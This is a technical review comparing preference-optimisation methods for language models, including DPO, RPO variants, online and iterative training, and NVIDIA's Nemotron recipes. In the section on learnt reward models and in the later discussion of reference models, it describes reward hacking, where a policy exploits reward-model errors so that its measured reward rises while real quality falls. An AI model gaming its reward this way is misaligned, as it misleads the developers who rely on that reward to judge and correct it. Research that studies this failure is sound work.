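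A model trained with DPO can also rank responses it did not write, because its implicit reward is easy to compute for any response. Researchers who compare "implicit reward models" with explicit ones usually mean models used this way. Hu and colleagues use "explicit" in another sense. They call their method *explicit* preference optimisation because its loss contains no implicit reward, although it needs no separate reward model.

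### Scores and labels on the same pairs

In the test with a ground-truth judge, RPO-bwd used exact scores for the stored pairs but did no better than DPO, which used only labels. Viano and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect scores to help.

Preference labels contain little information about the size of large reward gaps. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters would choose the worse response about seven times in 1,000 when the gap is 5 and two or three times in 1,000 when it is 6. Telling these gaps apart therefore takes hundreds of labels on similar pairs, whereas one accurate rating would be enough.

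Viano and colleagues express this as a bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one. With $N$ pairs and rewards between 0 and $R$, the known bound for DPO is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{C\,R^2e^{4R}}{N}},$$

leaving out a logarithmic term. $C$ is small when the data cover the responses of every policy that training could produce. If the training data also include rating gaps whose noise has variance $V$, a loss that uses them can replace $R^2e^{4R}$ with $R^2+V$. At $R=3$, the first expression is about 1.5 million and the second is $9+V$. Viano and colleagues note that the same argument works for distilled DPO, so the improvement comes from the ratings and does not require a new loss.

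These are upper bounds, and DPO may do much better in practice than its bound guarantees. Both bounds include the factor $C$, so ratings do not make up for responses missing from the data. The theory also assumes noisy Bradley-Terry labels, whereas in Sun and colleagues' test the higher-scoring response always received the preferred label, and most score gaps were probably small. Scores should matter less under those conditions.

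Scores also help when two responses are equally good, because RPO then has a target of zero and leaves the policy at the reference. Hu and colleagues proved that DPO-like losses cannot preserve a good reference model while improving a weak one, but their proof assumes the same loss function for every pair, so it does not directly cover RPO with real scores. RPO still moves the policy whenever the scores differ, however good the reference model is.

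### Combining ratings with labels

Viano and colleagues' own methods use both kinds of data. Ratings DPO (RDPO) starts from an objective that adds a rating $\hat r$ to the unknown reward $r$ behind the labels:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)+\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\hat r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

A smaller $\beta_1$ places more trust in the ratings. Solving for $r$ and substituting it into the Bradley-Terry loss, as in the derivation of DPO, gives

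$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RDPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\,\delta_\pi-\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\Delta\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the rating of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. This is exactly DPO with a reference model proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\hat r/\beta_1}$. RDPO is therefore another special case of RPO-bwd with an infinite target.

RDPO adds the contributions of the labels and ratings to the implicit reward gap. If 80% of raters prefer $y_w$, the rating gap is 1, and $\beta_1=\beta$, then the best implicit gap is 2.39, with 1.39 from the labels and 1 from the rating. When both reflect the same reward, RDPO counts it twice, which weakens the effective KL penalty to $\beta\beta_1/(\beta+\beta_1)$, or half of $\beta$ in this example. RDPO's theoretical guarantee applies to the objective with this weaker penalty.

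The second method, ML-RDPO, treats each rating gap as the true reward gap plus Gaussian noise of variance $V$. Maximising the joint likelihood of ratings and labels gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ML-RDPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta\,\delta_\pi)+\frac{(\Delta-\beta\,\delta_\pi)^2}{2V}.$$

The ML-RDPO loss is the sum of a DPO term and a weighted version of distilled DPO. Because the terms are separate, a pair without a rating can still contribute to the DPO term. With Mistral 7B and ratings for only half of the pairs, ML-RDPO did better than DPO. RDPO needs a rating for every pair, so a developer would first have to train a model to estimate the missing ones.

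Viano and colleagues trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on the UltraFeedback dataset, using its GPT-4 ratings. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the models' answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval and on ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts from chatbot users. Across the six combinations of model and benchmark, RDPO was the best method in three, ML-RDPO in two, and RPO in one (Llama-3.1-8B on AlpacaEval). DPO, IPO, SimPO and distilled DPO were not the best in any.

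RPO did better with small models. At 135 million parameters, RPO and a squared-loss version of RDPO were the two best methods. At 360 million, RDPO performed about as well as these two, and at 1.7 billion it was clearly ahead.

Uneven tuning makes the results for the larger models hard to interpret. Viano and colleagues tried five values of $\beta_1$ for RDPO and five of $V$ for ML-RDPO on Zephyr 7B, then reused the best for the other two models. They kept $\beta=0.1$ for most of the other methods. Such choices strongly affect the results. On AlpacaEval, the Zephyr win rate ranged from 11.7% to 23.4% across the five RDPO settings and from 2.4% to 23.5% across the five ML-RDPO settings. The starting model scored 15.1%. They retuned the baselines for the small models, and RPO did relatively well there.

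The RPO baseline may also not be RPO-bwd, because Viano and colleagues write its KL divergence in the opposite direction. If their code follows their formula, vanishing gradients may have reduced the baseline's performance, and the results are weak evidence about RPO-bwd.

The results also don't show that the labels made ML-RDPO perform better than distilled DPO. The best value of $V$ was 1/100, which gives the ratings so much weight that the labels hardly matter. For a pair with a rating gap of 1, the ML-RDPO loss is lowest at an implicit gap of 1.003, and the distilled DPO loss is lowest at 1. Viano and colleagues trained distilled DPO with a learning rate ten times lower because they found it needed one, so some of the difference in performance may come from optimisation.

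### When the ratings are wrong

A loss that keeps the preference labels has some protection against bad scores. If the two scores in a pair are swapped, RPO's target changes sign and training favours the worse response. RDPO always pushes towards the response labelled as preferred, and the scores affect only how hard it pushes. At $\beta=\beta_1=0.1$, a pair with a score gap of 1 starts with a push of 0.73 if the scores are correct and 0.27 if they are swapped, compared with 0.50 for DPO. Lowering $\beta_1$ to $1/40$ gives the scores more influence and changes these values to 0.98 and 0.02, so a pair with swapped scores has almost no effect on training at first.

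Viano and colleagues tested RDPO on Llama-3.1-8B by swapping the ratings in 10% and 30% of the training pairs. Performance dropped quickly at $\beta_1=1/40$ but hardly changed at $\beta_1=1/10$. Adding random noise to the ratings had a similar effect, and the lower level of trust in them held up better when the noise was large. They did not run these tests on RPO. RPO has no label term, which suggests it would be more fragile, although RPO-bwd's sigmoid would limit the influence of any one bad score.

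In theory, a suitable $\beta_1$ gives RDPO a guarantee at least as good as DPO's, even with very inaccurate ratings. But the formula for $\beta_1$ requires knowing how inaccurate the ratings are. The best value was also twenty times lower for the 1.7-billion-parameter model (0.005) than for the 7-billion-parameter models, even though the accuracy of a rating does not depend on the size of the policy. Viano and colleagues say that their theory does not explain this difference. In practice, a developer has to find $\beta_1$ by trial and error.

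### When the reward model has to be learnt

Human raters cannot score thousands of new responses during training, so a developer who has only their recorded choices must first train a reward model to imitate those choices. Sun and colleagues simulated this by hiding the ground-truth judge, training a reward model on preference pairs it had labelled, and using that model as the reward for online training. The judge then scored the finished policies as before. The table gives their win rates against the SFT model.

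| Method | Source of reward | 8B, LMSYS | 8B, AlpacaEval | 70B, LMSYS | 70B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Judge's labels | 70.5 | 71.6 | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| Offline RPO-bwd | Judge's scores | 69.1 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 80.9 |
| Online RPO-bwd | Learnt reward model | 57.3 | 58.5 | 52.9 | 52.2 |
| RLOO | Learnt reward model | 57.3 | 56.7 | 52.6 | 53.8 |

Online training with the learnt reward model barely improved on the SFT model and did far worse than DPO. On LMSYS prompts, online RPO-bwd raised the judge's average score about a third as much as DPO did at 8B, and about a tenth as much at 70B. Changing the loss made almost no difference, as RPO-bwd and RLOO scored within 2 points of each other in every column. Both methods had beaten their offline versions when the judge itself provided the reward, so the problem was the learnt reward model.

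During training, the reward from the learnt model kept rising while the judge's score fell. This is *reward hacking*, in which the policy raises its measured reward by exploiting errors in the reward model while the quality of its responses declines. The win rates in the table understate the problem because Sun and colleagues used the judge's scores on validation prompts to choose the best checkpoint. A developer without access to the judge would see only the rising reward and might train well past that checkpoint.

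These experiments don't show how well a carefully trained reward model would do. Sun and colleagues trained each reward model for a single epoch, starting from the SFT model, and left better training methods to future work. They don't report how accurately either reward model ranked new pairs. The 8B reward model used the Bradley-Terry loss, while the 70B used regression, which fits numerical targets. The lower win rates at 70B might therefore come from the training objective rather than model size.

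The KL penalty may also have been too weak. The very small penalties that Sun and colleagues tried for online RPO-bwd suit a judge whose scores are correct by definition. With a reward model that is accurate only near its training data, a stronger penalty would keep the policy closer to the reference model, leaving less room for reward hacking but also limiting any real improvement.

### How well do implicit rewards generalise?

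Rafailov and colleagues ended the original DPO paper by asking how DPO policies generalise to unfamiliar data, compared with policies trained on an explicit reward. Most later work has tested how accurately explicit reward models and DPO's implicit ones rank new pairs of responses, which is a related but narrower question.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same preference data, using models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 points lower at worst.

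The difference affected the policies too. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B with DPO, then had it write responses to new prompts, ranked them with one of the two reward models and trained on the results. After two rounds, the policy's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval had risen from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit one. The explicit model had learnt only from preference data, so a learnt reward model can be useful.

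Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause. They trained explicit and implicit reward models starting from the same language model, with the same Bradley-Terry loss. The explicit model computes its reward by applying one linear layer to the network's internal representation of the whole response, while the implicit model uses the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. The table gives the average accuracy over six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

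| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models generalised better to new wording but not to new subjects. After training on chat, the implicit models were about 10 points more accurate on mathematics and code. This is compatible with the results of Lin and colleagues, who tested only chat, summarisation and similar tasks. It would therefore be too strong to say that implicit rewards generalise worse in all respects.

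Razin and colleagues trace the weakness to the way a language model spreads probability over tokens. Suppose each response is a single token and training changes only the output layer. Each gradient step on the Bradley-Terry loss then raises the score of the preferred token and lowers that of the rejected one. Two tokens that never appear in the training data keep the same implicit reward however long training lasts, so the model's accuracy on them stays at 50%. An explicit reward model can still rank them if its internal representations of them resemble those of the training responses.

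With longer responses, training can even move the implicit reward in the wrong direction. Words that could fill the same place in a sentence compete for probability, so raising one word's probability may lower that of its synonyms. In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed, using only four wordings of each. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models remained perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time because they had learnt to prefer particular words.

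They also reject a common explanation, that an implicit reward model must learn to produce good answers while an explicit one only has to recognise them. They prove that an implicit model can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin of $\delta$ while its probability of writing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If that probability starts at $10^{-20}$ and $\delta/\beta=10$, it rises to at most about $2\times10^{-16}$. They also ran an experiment where the task was to find a route through a graph that visits each point once and returns to the start. Implicit models identified the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs but never generated one.

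### Why a better judge can produce a worse policy

Explicit reward models usually ranked responses more accurately in these comparisons, yet in Sun and colleagues' test DPO easily beat online training with an explicit reward model learnt from the same labels. Both findings can hold because ranking responses and writing them are different tasks. A DPO-trained policy does not use its implicit reward when it writes a response, so it can write well even if it would rank unfamiliar responses badly. Razin and colleagues suggest that relying on surface wording may also make DPO policies worse than those trained with RLHF, but Sun and colleagues' results show that a weak reward model can easily outweigh any such effect.

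Optimisation also makes a reward model's rare mistakes common. Suppose a reward model ranks 99% of held-out pairs correctly but gives a very high score to one unusual kind of bad answer. On a test set, this mistake lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point. In online training, the high reward reinforces such answers when the policy samples them, and the policy soon produces them regularly. Offline DPO avoids this feedback loop because it doesn't use a reward model to score new responses.

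Lin and colleagues' reward models had an easier task because the policy learnt from two rounds of rankings. This gave it fewer chances to exploit errors than online training, where every step rewards whatever the reward model currently overrates. They also compared explicit and implicit reward models in the same role, whereas Sun and colleagues compared online training with an explicit reward model to offline training without one. Sun and colleagues did not test an implicit reward in online training, and it might have failed in the same way or worse.

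A reward model trained only on the stored labels contains no new information about what people prefer. It may generalise from the labels better than a policy does, and it can score fresh responses, though it is least reliable on those. The reward model NVIDIA used to train Nemotron-4 did add information, because it had learnt from human ratings of several attributes. A program that checks mathematical answers does too. An explicit reward is much easier to justify when it draws on sources like these than when it is quickly trained on the stored labels alone.

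### What reward gaps leave undetermined

Even with perfect reward scores, both responses in a pair can lose probability, because RPO, like DPO, constrains only the gap between them. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three responses, A, B and C, which have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 under the reference model. The training data contain only one comparison, in which B beats A, so C never appears.

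Suppose $\beta=1$ and the target reward gap is 1. The ratio of B's probability to A's must then rise by a factor of $e$, from 0.75 to 2.04. Many policies satisfy this, including the two in the table.

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| A and B keep their total | 23% | 47% | 30% |
| A and B both fall | 5% | 10% | 85% |

The RPO loss is zero for both trained policies, even though the preferred response has lost two thirds of its probability in the second.

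Im and colleagues add a penalty for changes in the pair's total probability. They use length-normalised probabilities, $\bar\pi(y\mid x)=\pi(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$, because the probability of a long response is extremely small:

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)^2.$$

If each response in the example is one token long, the penalty is zero for the first trained policy and about $2.3\lambda$ for the second. N-DPO is DPO with this penalty and a length-normalised reward, and the same penalty is also applied to SimPO.

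Long responses can become much more or less likely even when this total stays fixed. Two 400-token responses might each have an average probability of 0.5 per token. If the averages change to 0.51 and 0.49, their sum stays the same, but the first response becomes about 2,750 times as likely. The penalty therefore discourages large drops but does not guarantee that unseen responses keep their original share of the probability.

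Keeping the total fixed is also not always right. A good policy should make both responses less likely if both are poor and more likely if both are good, but the gap between their rewards can be the same in either case. Viano and colleagues leave the use of individual ratings to future work. QRPO, the pointwise method of Matrenok and colleagues, already uses individual scores to set a separate target for each response.

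Im and colleagues also examined which tokens lose probability. After DPO training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most tokens' log-probabilities had changed by less than 2.5. But the token that fell furthest in a response typically dropped by about 10, making it about 22,000 times less likely. A few such tokens account for much of the fall in a response's total probability. This helps to explain how a model can write better answers even as the probability of the preferred training responses declines. The penalty mainly reduced these extreme drops and had little effect on most other tokens.

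They trained three models on UltraFeedback. In the table, "chat" is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, and "benchmarks" is the average change, in percentage points, from the starting model on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Chat, DPO | Chat, N-DPO | Benchmarks, DPO | Benchmarks, N-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 23.7% | 25.5% | −2.8 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.7% | 25.0% | −3.3 | +3.0 |
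| OLMo 7B | 9.0% | 9.9% | −1.6 | +0.7 |

N-DPO did better than DPO on both measures for all three models. Llama's relative gain on chat was 15%, although the paper's abstract puts it at over 20%. The penalty helped less reliably with SimPO. It slightly lowered the chat results for Mistral and Llama. It raised OLMo's from 5.2% to 8.7%, but OLMo's average benchmark score ended 4.8 points below the starting model's, compared with 0.7 points below for ordinary SimPO.

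NVIDIA's remedy, an SFT term on the preferred response, gave worse chat results in these experiments. With DPO plus SFT, Llama's win rate fell to 4.1%, below the starting model's 18.8%, though Mistral's benchmark scores improved by 3.9 points. NVIDIA gave its SFT term a tiny weight when it used RPO, so the Llama result does not show that such a small term is harmful.

The penalty did not consistently make the implicit reward more accurate. On HelpSteer2, which the models had not trained on, N-DPO raised Llama's accuracy from 68.2% to 75.0% but lowered Mistral's from 66.2% to 56.3%. The same penalty would work with an RPO loss, but Im and colleagues tested it only with preference labels, not explicit scores.

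## What do fresh responses and repeated rounds add?

Stored pairs contain no information about responses that nobody sampled, so an offline loss can move probability towards bad text without penalty. If the policy generates new responses during training, that text enters the data, and the reward model can give it a low score. A developer can collect new responses at every step or once per round, and can also replace the reference model between rounds.

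### Four ways to run the same loss

Sun and colleagues describe four procedures, which all start with the SFT model as both the policy and the reference model.

Offline RPO first collects several responses to every prompt and scores them. Training then runs on this fixed dataset.

Online RPO starts with prompts alone. At each step, the current policy writes $K$ responses to each prompt in a batch, the reward model scores them, and the optimiser makes one update.

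Iterative offline RPO repeats the offline procedure in rounds. At the start of each round, the latest policy becomes the reference model and generates responses to a set of prompts. The reward model scores the responses, and the policy trains on them until the round ends.

Iterative online RPO runs the online procedure several times. Each run starts from the policy that the previous run produced and uses it as the reference model.

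| Procedure | When the policy writes new responses | When the reference model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Never | Never |
| Online | Every step | Never |
| Iterative offline | Start of each round | Start of each round |
| Iterative online | Every step | Start of each round |

Online training is slow because every update has to wait for new responses. In iterative offline training, many machines can generate a whole round's responses in parallel. Sun and colleagues also expect iterative offline training to cause less reward hacking, since the policy has fewer than ten chances to adapt to the reward model's errors, but they did not test this.

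### Fresh responses with the true judge

Online training gave a higher win rate than offline training in all eight comparisons that used scores from the ground-truth judge and four responses per prompt.

| Loss | Model | LMSYS, offline | LMSYS, online | AlpacaEval, offline | AlpacaEval, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPO-bwd | 8B | 70.2% | 78.6% | 72.3% | 77.9% |
| RPO-bwd | 70B | 77.1% | 85.7% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
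| RPO-sqloo | 8B | 60.1% | 77.9% | 63.8% | 74.8% |
| RPO-sqloo | 70B | 76.1% | 78.5% | 73.4% | 76.1% |

RPO-bwd gained between 4.5 and 8.6 points. The gains for RPO-sqloo at 70B come from single runs and are small enough that they could be due to chance.

The 70B online runs achieved this with at most 13% of an epoch, or about 16,000 prompts and 64,000 responses, whereas an offline epoch with four responses per prompt uses 120,000 prompts and 480,000 responses. A likely reason is that the offline responses all come from the SFT model. As the policy improves, comparing those responses gives less information about the mistakes the policy still makes.

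The two set-ups also used different batch sizes, and Sun and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 10 steps online but every 50 offline. Online training therefore had more checkpoints to choose from, but the extra checkpoints are unlikely to explain a gain of several points on separate test prompts.

### An independent comparison

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, asked how fresh the responses need to be. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they updated the model that writes the responses to match the policy. They call training *semi-online* when they update that model every few steps. A program checked the answers to mathematics problems, and an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the chat responses. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2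 with a GPT-4 judge, and the ArenaHard score with a GPT-4o judge.

| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, every step | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
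| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On mathematics, the semi-online, online and GRPO results are too close to tell apart, given standard errors of 1.1 to 1.3 points. Responses up to 100 steps old worked as well as new ones. In chat training, however, updating every 100 steps was unstable, and updating every 10 gave a lower ArenaHard score than updating every 5.

The large gap between offline and online chat training is partly a result of the set-up. Training ran for 1,500 steps of 32 prompts drawn from only 1,000 different prompts, so each one came up about 48 times. Offline DPO reused the same pair of responses each time, while online DPO used new ones. The mathematics data contained over 250,000 problems, so the 5-point gain there is a better guide to what fresh responses add when prompts are plentiful.

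The chat runs partly isolate the effect of fresh responses. All the DPO versions kept the original reference model and used the same β and learning rate, so their gains did not depend on replacing the reference.

Lanchantin and colleagues also tried adding an SFT term on the preferred response, which NVIDIA uses to counter falling probabilities. It did not help in their online and semi-online mathematics runs, they explain, because the probabilities of preferred responses did not fall much even without the term.

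Online training improved only what the scorer measured. Accuracy on MATH500 dropped from 47.4% to 35.0% after online DPO on chat prompts alone. Responses also grew longer because the reward model scored longer ones higher, so the researchers divided rewards by length when choosing checkpoints. Sun and colleagues evaluated their models only by the judge's scores, which would not show a loss of mathematical ability.

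### Three rounds of training

Sun and colleagues ran three rounds of RPO-bwd at 70B, both offline and online, and three rounds of offline DPO at 8B. The table shows win rates against the original SFT model.

| Training | Test | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO, 8B | LMSYS | 68.0% | 76.1% | 83.0% |
| Offline DPO, 8B | AlpacaEval | 68.6% | 81.2% | 84.5% |
| Offline RPO-bwd, 70B | LMSYS | 75.9% | 85.2% | 90.3% |
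| Offline RPO-bwd, 70B | AlpacaEval | 79.3% | 88.1% | 92.2% |
| Online RPO-bwd, 70B | LMSYS | 85.7% | 88.3% | 90.1% |
| Online RPO-bwd, 70B | AlpacaEval | 85.5% | 88.0% | 93.8% |

Every round helped, and two offline rounds did about as well as one online round. Sun and colleagues conclude that the advantage of online training shrinks with more rounds. The win rates support this, but win rates above 90% have little room to grow. The online model's lead in average reward shrank on LMSYS prompts, from 0.16 after the first round to 0.08 after the third, but not on AlpacaEval, where it went from 0.10 to 0.11.

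These results do not show how much of the improvement came from starting new rounds. The first offline round used 120,000 prompts, the second used 100,000 new ones, and the third combined 50,000 new prompts with 50,000 from the first round. By the end, the offline models had trained for about 2.7 times as many steps as in round one, on more varied prompts, with fresher responses and a newer reference model. The first online round stopped after 13% of an epoch, so continuing it might have produced some of the later gains. A useful control would train for the same number of steps on the same prompts without replacing the reference model.

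### Why a new reference model differs from a smaller β

As with REBEL, if every round reached its exact optimum, several rounds would have the same effect as one round with a smaller β. Replacing the reference model can still matter because real training takes small gradient steps, and the optimum may be much harder to reach in one case than in the other.

Consider a policy with one adjustable score per response and three possible responses:

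| Response | Reward | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10% |
| B | 0.9 | 80% |
| C | 0 | 10% |

The REINFORCE gradient for each score is the response's reward minus the average reward (0.82 here), all multiplied by the response's probability. This gives +0.018 for A, +0.064 for B and −0.082 for C. B's score rises more than A's because B is more common. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the average reward has risen to 0.83, but the probability of A, the best response, has fallen to 9.7%. A KL penalty does not change this step for any β, because the policy still equals the reference model and the penalty's gradient is zero.

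Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that this effect can become extreme. They measure a policy's *coverage* by the average number of samples needed to find a best response. In their example, the starting model needs at most six. REINFORCE then makes the best response exponentially rare while the average reward keeps rising. With so few good samples left, the gradient almost vanishes and training stalls. The number of steps needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the highest possible reward grows exponentially with $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. This *coverage collapse* occurs even with exact gradients, and a penalty for moving away from the starting model does not prevent it. A penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy pulls the policy back strongly only once the best response is already very rare.

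They solve this by using a strong penalty and regularly replacing the reference model. Each round's optimum is then close to the current policy, which makes it easier to reach. In the example above, one round at $\beta=1$, solved exactly, raises the probability of A from 10% to 11.6%. After 10 such rounds it is 25%, and after 50 it is 95%. The optimum of a single round at $\beta=0.02$ is the same policy that those 50 rounds reach, but gradient steps towards it first make A less likely.

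Huang and colleagues also give a guarantee for rounds that are not solved exactly. If the starting model needs $C$ samples on average to find a best response, then after $T$ rounds the policy's average reward is within

$$\frac{\beta\,\log(2C)}{T}$$

of the best possible. With $C=6$ and $\beta=1$, 25 rounds bring it within 0.1. The theorem requires each round to end very close to its optimum, however. In this case the KL divergence from the optimum can be at most about one millionth.

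With fresh responses and a fixed reference model, RPO-sqloo has the same average gradient as penalised REINFORCE, so it can suffer the same collapse. Huang and colleagues prove that a pairwise squared loss avoids this collapse if each round samples its responses from the latest policy and uses that policy as the reference. This method is iterative offline RPO with the squared distance. The proof assumes that training adjusts only a linear layer on top of fixed features and that the true reward is linear in those features. None of their theorems cover RPO-bwd.

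The theory is also a poor explanation for the gains that Sun and colleagues saw. Its recommended settings are a strong penalty and many rounds, but they ran three rounds of online RPO-bwd with an effective penalty (β/η) of 0.001 or less. They did not measure whether good responses became rarer during training.

Lanchantin and colleagues provide some practical evidence that an old reference model can make training unstable. In online DPO on mathematics, keeping the original reference led to a collapse in response length and lower rewards, while updating the reference along with the policy kept training stable. Short answers were more often correct at the start, and in the unstable runs the policy learned to make its answers ever shorter. But their online runs updated the reference at every step, so the policy and the reference were identical whenever the gradient was computed. DPO then gives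 every pair the same weight, β/2, and doesn't pull the policy towards any earlier model. This is very different from the strongly penalised rounds in the theory. GRPO also did well on the same problems with a fixed reference model and a very weak penalty.

Replacing the reference model also removes a safeguard, because after several rounds the KL penalty no longer ties the policy to the original model. Sun and colleagues argue that new rounds carry less risk of reward hacking than a smaller β because each new reference model is "quality-controlled". That depends on a reliable quality check. If the same flawed reward model is used to choose the checkpoint, the next round starts from a policy that already exploits the reward model's errors.

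### RPO in Nemotron and related models

NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct with one stage of DPO followed by three rounds of RPO. Each round used the previous round's model as its starting point and reference. NVIDIA does not mention new responses in its account of these rounds, so they may not have used any, unlike iterative offline RPO.

| Stage | MT-Bench | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
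| DPO | 7.90 | 88.5% | 61.7% |
| RPO, round 1 | 8.21 | 91.1% | 78.2% |
| RPO, round 2 | 8.31 | 91.8% | 79.9% |
| RPO, round 3 | 8.22 | 92.3% | 79.9% |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. That round used nearly twice as many preference pairs as the DPO stage, with looser filtering, so we cannot attribute all of the improvement to the new loss.

NVIDIA used RPO again for a family of reasoning models, described in *Llama-Nemotron* (2025). The 49-billion-parameter Super model first had a short run of RLOO, in which a program checked whether responses followed detailed instructions. It then had two rounds of online RPO, each lasting 500 steps, with scores from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. These rounds raised its ArenaHard score from 69.1 to 88.1 and improved its results on every other benchmark NVIDIA used except IFEval.

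The new reference model probably contributed little to the second round. NVIDIA set β to 0.00001 and η to 3, so a score gap of 0.1 gives a target of 0.3 for the implicit reward gap. Even if training changed the difference in log-ratios between two responses by 1,000, the implicit reward gap would change by only 0.01. At these settings the reference model has almost no influence on the loss, and a second round is close to training for longer.

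The family's other models were trained differently. For the same stage, the 253-billion-parameter Ultra model went through 30 steps of GRPO with eight responses per prompt. The 8-billion-parameter Nano model went through two rounds of offline RPO on its own responses. The first round taught it when to show its reasoning, and the second taught it to follow instructions. After both rounds, its IFEval score had risen from 69.9% to 79.3% with reasoning on and to 82.1% with reasoning off.

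None of this is a controlled comparison of losses. In the Super model, RLOO and RPO were used for different tasks with different rewards, and GRPO was used on a model five times as large. *Llama-Nemotron* reports no run in which two losses started from the same model with the same prompts, scorer and number of steps. The paper shows that online RPO can work in a large production model, but another online method might have done equally well.

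Later Nemotron models rely mainly on other methods. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes GRPO training on many kinds of task, with 16 responses per prompt, followed by distillation from more than ten specialised teacher models. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) also uses GRPO for agentic tasks.

Several of these models still have a separate RLHF stage, including those described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) explains how responses are scored in a recipe based on Nano's. A generative reward model, which is a language model, compares every pair of responses to a prompt, and the results are combined into a score for each response. Either GRPO or RPO could use such scores, so the RLHF stage doesn't show whether NVIDIA still uses RPO.

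NVIDIA still uses fresh responses and repeated rounds, though it no longer uses the reward-aware preference optimisation loss. During distillation, Ultra wrote its own responses and the teacher models scored every token. After the first round, NVIDIA trained new teachers from the improved model, then distilled those in a second round.

A close relative of RPO is also used outside NVIDIA. Huang and colleagues report that the Kimi K1.5 and K2 models were trained with a squared loss that matches log-ratios to rewards, and that the reference model was regularly replaced during training. The loss subtracts the average reward for the prompt instead of comparing two responses. This is slightly inaccurate because the average differs from the correct constant, $\beta\log Z(x)$, which cancels out in a pairwise loss.

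### Testing the two recommendations

Sun and colleagues recommend iterative online training for developers who have a strong reward model or a program that checks answers. For developers who can pay for plenty of human labelling, they recommend iterative offline training, with new preferences collected in each round. They prefer RPO-bwd in both cases.

Good evidence supports the online part of the first recommendation. Online training won all eight comparisons with the true judge, and Lanchantin and colleagues found the same advantage with a different loss and different scorers. Their semi-online results suggest that a developer can save time by reusing each version of the policy for several steps. But the scorer has to be strong, as the failure with a learnt reward model showed. It also has to cover the abilities the developer wants to keep, as the fall in MATH500 accuracy showed.

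The case for RPO-bwd in particular is weaker. Uneven tuning may explain part of its lead over RLOO, and Sun and colleagues did not test GRPO or online DPO. They cite Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1 as examples of their first recommendation, but those models were trained with RLOO and GRPO, respectively. The evidence for repeated rounds is only suggestive, because no experiment separated their effect from those of extra training and new prompts.

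For the second recommendation, the 8B DPO and 70B RPO-bwd results both show offline training improving over three rounds with new labels. But the labels came from a judge whose ratings were always consistent, and the second round alone used 100,000 new prompts, more than nine times the number in HelpSteer2, the human-rated dataset used to train the judge. Human labels would be noisier, and a typical labelling budget would be much smaller.

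RPO-bwd is also poorly suited to human preference data, because it needs a score for each response and human raters usually just choose the better of two. The developer would have to ask for ratings or train a reward model on the choices, which adds another source of error. Even with the judge's exact scores, offline RPO-bwd did no better than DPO. The developer could follow the same schedule with DPO and avoid the extra step.
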